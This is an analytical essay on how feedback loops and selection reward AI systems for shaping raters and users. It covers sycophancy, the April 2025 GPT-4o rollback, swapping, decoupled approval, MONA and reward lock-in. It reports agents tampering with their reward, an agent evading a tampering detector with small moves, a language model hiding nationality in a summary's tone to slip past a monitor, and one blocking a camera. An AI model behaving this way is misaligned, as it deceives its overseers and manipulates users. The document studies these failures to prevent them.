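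Live ratings also reward influence that takes effect immediately. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies increased users' trust, preference and dependence. But more sycophancy doesn't always raise ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with a chatbot gave the ordinary model an average satisfaction rating of 4.41, compared with 3.76 for an objective persona. Two sycophantic personas also averaged lower than the ordinary model.

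On a public leaderboard, a visitor typically sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Any general goodwill towards chatbots cancels out, and a new taste helps every model with the preferred style. Suppose a model appears in 2 per cent of a voter's matches. It can then benefit from a taste it gave her in only one of every fifty later matches, and its opponent in that match may share the style. This makes r, the chance that a learner inherits a state its own policy produced, far too low for selection to favour influencing voters when doing so loses immediate votes. A developer who submits several versions and releases the highest-ranked one is still running an outer loop, but that loop mainly selects for replies that win votes immediately.

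However, voters may bring habits from elsewhere. Someone who uses one company's chatbot every day may come to prefer its style and then vote for it on the leaderboard without knowing which model she is choosing. The most popular chatbot would gain most, because it would have influenced the most voters' preferences.

### Tests that keep each user on one version

An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a product and compares the results. If each user stays with one version for the whole test, that version receives all the later feedback that its outputs have affected. In the earlier notation, r is 1, which is above the ½ that the prisoner's dilemma requires. Each version's score then includes any gain or loss from changing its users, and a developer who looks only at the scores can't separate this effect from the quality of the replies.

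Persistent rater state affects some measures in such a test more than others. Thumbs-up ratings include all the goodwill that a version has built up. A side-by-side comparison removes the effect of general goodwill, but not the effect of tastes that raters have newly acquired. Usage figures may include return visits from users who liked earlier conversations, and may miss the complaints of users who left.

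Small effects are enough to decide a large test. Suppose half of all users would give a thumbs-up, and one version raises this by a single percentage point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with one response from each user, a company needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

users for each version. Two groups of that size would have made up less than 0.02 per cent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. An effect as weak as the covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues measured could therefore decide which version a company released, if it affected clicks and the versions were otherwise equal.

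A one-day A/B test mostly measures immediate appeal, but a test that runs for several weeks can also pick up slow changes, such as growing attachment or irritation. A/B tests select too rarely to be a strong outer loop, but companies already run them routinely.

A user decides whether to open the app before she sees today's reply, so yesterday's reply can affect that decision but today's can't. A learner trained to increase return visits is therefore rewarded directly for changing her habits, without any hidden mechanism. Good answers also bring people back, and the metric can't distinguish them from answers that foster dependence. The month-long trials give some reason for concern, since people kept wanting to use relationship-seeking models despite no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

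### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of selection on user approval. OpenAI's accounts show several stages at which users' reactions could shape the model. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and combines the promising ones into a candidate. It then scores the candidate on fixed test sets, has expert staff try it, and runs an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test results include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By May 2025, GPT-4o had been through five major updates in about a year.

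The April candidate included a new signal from users' clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the memory feature made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before release, the model did well on the test sets, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, while some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

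*The New York Times* reported in November 2025, citing OpenAI employees, that users in the test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, the test measured at least one effect of earlier conversations on users' later behaviour.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

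The case shows that selection on user approval can push a deployed language model towards flattery, and that selection in an outer loop can override the concerns of people who notice the problem. User approval influenced the model's selection twice, through the reward signal in training and through the A/B test that helped decide the release. Checks that relied on approval at both points were poorly suited to detecting a model that gained too much approval through flattery.

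The ChatGPT case doesn't by itself show that anything selected the model for changing its users. Flattery that pleases people immediately would have produced the same clicks and test results even if users had forgotten each conversation by the next morning. The training clicks are especially weak evidence of lasting influence because they presumably came from people using earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the April model couldn't have affected their mood. It could benefit from changing its own users only in the A/B test. The reported rise in daily returns is consistent with this, but people also return to a product because they enjoyed it, and the model might have won on clicks alone.

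Lasting changes in users might even have counted against the update. OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This may mean that users enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it or stop trusting it. If so, the A/B test was too short to detect this delayed reaction, as with clickbait, and the model would have failed a longer test.

OpenAI's own records could help settle this. If flattery only had an immediate effect on ratings, the new version's lead in thumbs-up clicks should have appeared on the first day of the test and stayed level, whereas if it was changing users, the lead should have grown or shrunk as they had more conversations. The withdrawal also came close to the missing experiment, because it returned everyone to a version they had rated a week earlier. OpenAI could check whether heavy users of the flattering version then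 rated the old one more generously or more critically than before. Publicity about the flattery would complicate that comparison, and the new version was fully available for only a few days. OpenAI's two accounts include neither analysis.

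## Ways to break the link between an output and later feedback

An output benefits from later feedback through a chain of steps, and breaking any one step prevents this. Developers can bring in new raters, move learners between raters, change what the update rule credits, or stop collecting feedback while the learner trains.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which stops a learner from receiving the later benefits of its own actions. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. Learner i is in copy j at step t when

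j = (i + t) mod N

where "mod N" means that the count starts again after the last copy. Each learner collects one reward and leaves, and the next learner inherits the effects of what it did. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop makes its next selection. The method assumes that the copies are similar and don't influence one another.

Swapping works especially well against population-based training (PBT), which ranks learners against each other. With swapping, a cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma lowers a learner's own score by half a point and raises a rival's by a full point.

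In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to about 20 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. Chance is a plausible cause. With these settings, PBT overwrites two of the ten learners after every step based on a single score, so a cooperative learner could spread by luck before the inner loop corrects it.

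Swapping also worked when REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop. Ten of 30 Q-learning runs failed without swapping, but all passed with it. Q-learning had failed because a learner's current move was a good predictor of the previous move in its environment. With swapping, a different learner made that previous move.

### The five learners again, with rotation

Rotation reverses the outcome in the example of five learners with no inner loop. Without it, the number of defectors never rose above two, and cooperation recovered. The next table differs only in that every learner moves one place along after each step. Learner 1 inherits learner 2's last move, learner 2 inherits learner 3's, and so on, with learner 5 inheriting learner 1's.

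| Step | Moves | Scores | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C C C C | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Copies 1 over 2, adding a defector |
| 2 | D D C C C | ½, ½, 0, 0, −1 | Copies 1 over 5, adding a defector |
| 3 | D D C C D | −½, ½, 0, 0, −½ | Copies 2 over 1; both already defect |
| 4 | D D C C D | −½, ½, 0, −1, −½ | Copies 2 over 4, adding a defector |
| 5 | D D C D D | −½, ½, 0, −½, −½ | Copies 2 over 1; both already defect |
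| 6 | D D C D D | −½, ½, −1, −½, −½ | Copies 2 over 3, removing the last cooperator |

With rotation, a defector lowers the score of whichever learner arrives after it instead of its own next score. If that learner cooperates, it scores −1 and PBT overwrites it. All five learners defect after four to seven selections, depending on how the tie at step 1 is broken. Two learners that start cooperating together among defectors disappear within three steps, although without rotation they were enough for cooperation to take over.

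Goodwill that builds up slowly is harder to deal with, because each chatbot eventually returns to the same rater. Suppose ten chatbots rotate among ten raters whose carry-over is 0.97 per answer. In the goodwill example, one cultivating answer adds a total of about 3.2 points to later ratings. The chatbot that wrote it gets 0.28 points of this on its later visits, which is more than the 0.2 it gave up. But the other nine get 0.33 points each on average and give up nothing. An outer loop that ranks the chatbots would therefore select against cultivation, while one that adjusts each chatbot to raise its own long-run total would favour it.

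### Why swapping failed in the news simulation

In the simulated news service, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users drifted under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly slowed learning.

Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge. The copies start with the same users, but users of type 3 might later prefer football in one copy and politics in another. A learner adapted to the first copy then makes poor predictions in the second. In the unit tests, the copies differ only in their last move or the position of a switch, and the best immediate action is the same in all of them.

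Swapping also can't prevent drift that learners have no incentive to cause. In the simulation, every recommendation, whichever learner makes it, strengthens the user's interest in what she was shown, so much of the drift would have remained even if swapping had removed the incentive entirely.

The failure also casts some doubt on the original finding. If PBT had increased drift by selecting for it, swapping should have reduced the increase. The disruption from diverging copies may have hidden this reduction, or much of the extra drift may have had a simpler cause, such as PBT producing accurate recommenders sooner.

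Swapping would face further difficulties in real services. A company can't copy its users the way it can copy a program, and users talk to one another, so separate groups are never fully independent. Swapping also needs several competing learners. If a company trains a single chatbot on everyone's feedback, moving it between raters achieves little, because each rater will next meet the same chatbot.

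### Rotating people instead of environments

With human raters, the equivalent of swapping is changing which version of a system each person interacts with. A company running an A/B test could choose a version at random for each conversation, instead of assigning each person to one version for the whole test.

Showing raters both kinds of answer in random order can reverse the result. In the earlier example of a padded and a plain chatbot, with a carry-over of 0.8, the padded one scored 0.2 higher when each chatbot had its own raters, but 0.2 lower when raters saw both.

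Running both designs would measure the influence. The 0.4 difference between the two results is the goodwill that the padded version's own users have built up. A company could use the test that randomises each answer to choose between versions, and the other test to find out how each version affects people over time.

It would need the second test because randomising each conversation also hides delayed harm. If flattery gradually made users distrustful, their distrust would lower both versions' scores equally, and the flattering version could still score higher because of its immediate appeal.

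Randomising also doesn't protect the raters from being changed. If every version compliments them, every rater's goodwill rises by the same amount. No version gains an advantage, but the company's average rating rises, which looks like progress. If the compliments make raters prefer warmth instead of raising their general goodwill, every warm version benefits, including the one that caused the change.

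Using new raters in each round breaks the link earlier, because a new rater's state doesn't depend on previous outputs. This works only if the raters really are new. They may have used the company's chatbot at home, and earlier versions may have affected who signs up to be a rater. Raters also change during a session, so the company should still show them the different versions in random order. Constant replacement also has a drawback, because experienced raters may notice mistakes that newcomers miss.

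### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Decoupled approval* keeps the same rater but asks her about a different action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant might learn to change her preferences to make her easier to satisfy.

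At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for feedback on the other, u. The feedback then adjusts only the probability of u:

change in parameters = learning rate × feedback on u × direction that makes u more likely

Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 points to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary learner gets the 10 points for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. With decoupling, the points go to whichever action the agent asked about, which it chose independently of whether it pressed the button.

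The proof uses the same cancellation that makes a myopic policy gradient ignore an inherited bonus. Let the feedback be δ(u) + c, where δ(u) is the rater's true approval of u and c is the distortion caused by the action taken. The average update is then

E[(δ(u) + c) ∇log π(u)] = E[δ(u) ∇log π(u)] + E[c] × 0

so the distortion disappears and only true approval affects learning on average.

The guarantee holds only if the distortion adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible query, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The guarantee also requires accurate approval. The learner has a discount factor of zero, so the rater must judge each action's long-term consequences herself.

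They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives its feedback through a pair of blocks, with the distance between them representing a number, and it can push the blocks to change that number. These are the main results:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
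| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic training on approval, without any decoupling. Those agents interfered with the blocks when they passed by but didn't seek them out. Adding decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A trained network supplied the approval in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could judge actions that never happened.

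The Q-learning version needs an extra correction. An agent asks about its favoured action most often, so it updates that action's estimate most often. Uesato and colleagues divide each update by the probability of asking about that action, so that all estimates move at the same average speed. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 per cent. Equal speeds also remove the coupling between estimates that let Q-learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the same correction should help a learner pass that test, though no one seems to have tried it.

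### Decoupled approval with a rater who remembers

Decoupled approval can handle some kinds of lasting rater state. If earlier answers have put a rater in a generous mood and she adds one point to every score, the extra point cancels out. The block experiment included a simple form of lasting state, because moving one of the two blocks distorted the feedback at every later step.

A change in the rater's taste doesn't cancel out, because it breaks the assumption that the distortion is the same for every query. If she has come to prefer warm answers, her feedback rises on a warm query but not on a plain one. The learner will then become warmer, just as it would under an ordinary myopic policy gradient.

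Text causes a more basic problem, because a rater usually has to read an answer to judge it. If the chatbot sends her a plain answer but asks her to rate one padded with a compliment, she still reads the compliment, which can immediately raise that answer's mark. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself, and acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption. Decoupling is more useful when a rater can judge an action without experiencing it, as with a proposal to book a certain hotel.

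An outer loop can also restore the incentive to influence later feedback. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the rater's mood depends on the action taken and her deduction for cooperating depends on the query. A policy's average feedback is then the same as without decoupling, so it rises as the policy cooperates more. The inner loop still learns to defect, but a developer who compares learners by their average feedback will favour the cooperative ones. Uesato and colleagues list optimisers that work on several timescales among the features that make it hard to determine what a system is optimising.

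### Myopic training with a far-sighted rater

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) is the method behind the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues on control incentives. It breaks the link between an action and later reward by training each step only on that step's own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

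One of their experiments closely resembles a case where an output influences a later judge. A language model reads a loan application and writes a summary that is meant to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent of the time, so the model could get more reward by hiding nationality in the summary.

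Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this through tone. For two applicants with identical finances, the summary praised the Welsh woman's low debt-to-income ratio and warned that the English woman had little money to spare. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the decisions became more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply.

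MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made almost no difference. These results held across five runs of each method. The monitor contributed little. In one run, the model was accidentally rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary learner still hid it in the tone.

The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In another version, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The tone trick came back because the summary could earn reward by influencing the frozen copy. A developer who used next week's return visits as "approval" for today's answer would make the same mistake with people. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers predict an action's value without seeing what it led to.

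Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small puzzle world where an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. A fully myopic agent did the task properly when its overseer's forecasts were good. When the forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still catch those systems' mistakes in other ways.

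MONA also does not change the outer loop that selects among agents. Its theorem covers what one action can gain under the training objective, and its experiments did not repeatedly copy the most successful agents. The learners that failed the prisoner's-dilemma test under PBT were already myopic, so adding approval to their reward would not by itself have prevented the failure. If a company trained ten MONA agents, each with its own overseer, and kept the one with the highest approval, it would favour an agent that had won over its overseer in earlier episodes.

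The company could fix this by having a separate panel choose between the agents. Panelists who had never met any of the agents would not favor one because of goodwill it had earned. Like a withheld test set, the panel would gradually stop being independent if the company used it repeatedly.

### Freezing the raters' judgement

Standard RLHF already prevents a policy from changing its own feedback during a training run, because it freezes the reward model. *The Specification Trap* (2025) stresses the drawback that the system has no live connection to the values behind the reward model between rounds of retraining, and that each retraining only produces another frozen object.

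People's judgements change without any AI trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

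Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the participants' choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and decision patterns were unstable than for stable people, and it grew over time for the unstable group. So a frozen model can become outdated within days. But refitting the reward model after every change will fit it partly to noise, because some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning as the sessions went on, and others seemed to answer more or less at random, perhaps because they were tired.

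Carroll and colleagues describe a worse problem, which they call *reward lock-in*. Freezing preferences removes the reward for making people easier to please, but it can create a reward for stopping them from changing their minds. Suppose a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If developers record his preferences before this happens, the best policy under those preferences leaves him alone. If they record them afterwards, the best policy keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and tries to convert him again if he starts to lose interest, because the recorded preferences still determine the reward.

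Retraining the recommender may not undo its effect on Bob. When the developers ask him again what he wants, he may say more conspiracy content, because the recommender has kept him wanting it. They could ask new people instead, but a personal assistant is supposed to serve Bob, and other people can't tell the developers what he prefers.

Optimizing for a person's original preferences doesn't always stop a system from changing that person, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because its fixed objective doesn't count the −10 he now gives every step.

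In these examples, the system acts on the same person whose preferences it treats as fixed. In ordinary RLHF, the annotators and the users are mostly different people, so the policy has little opportunity to keep the annotators' preferences from changing. But a chatbot trained on last year's tastes may keep encouraging those tastes in millions of users, some of whom become next year's annotators. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that personalised assistants also treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target.

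Other objectives are meant to allow some change in preferences without rewarding influence. One scores actions by the preferences a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This avoids holding her to her old views, but developers must somehow estimate how she would have changed, and the system gets no credit for helping her develop better preferences than those. A stricter rule, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

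*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would let people set the limits themselves, through *meta-preferences* about how far a system may shift what they want or believe. A user might allow a tutor to change her taste in novels but not her politics. But meta-preferences are also part of rater state, so a system that could change them could loosen its own limits.
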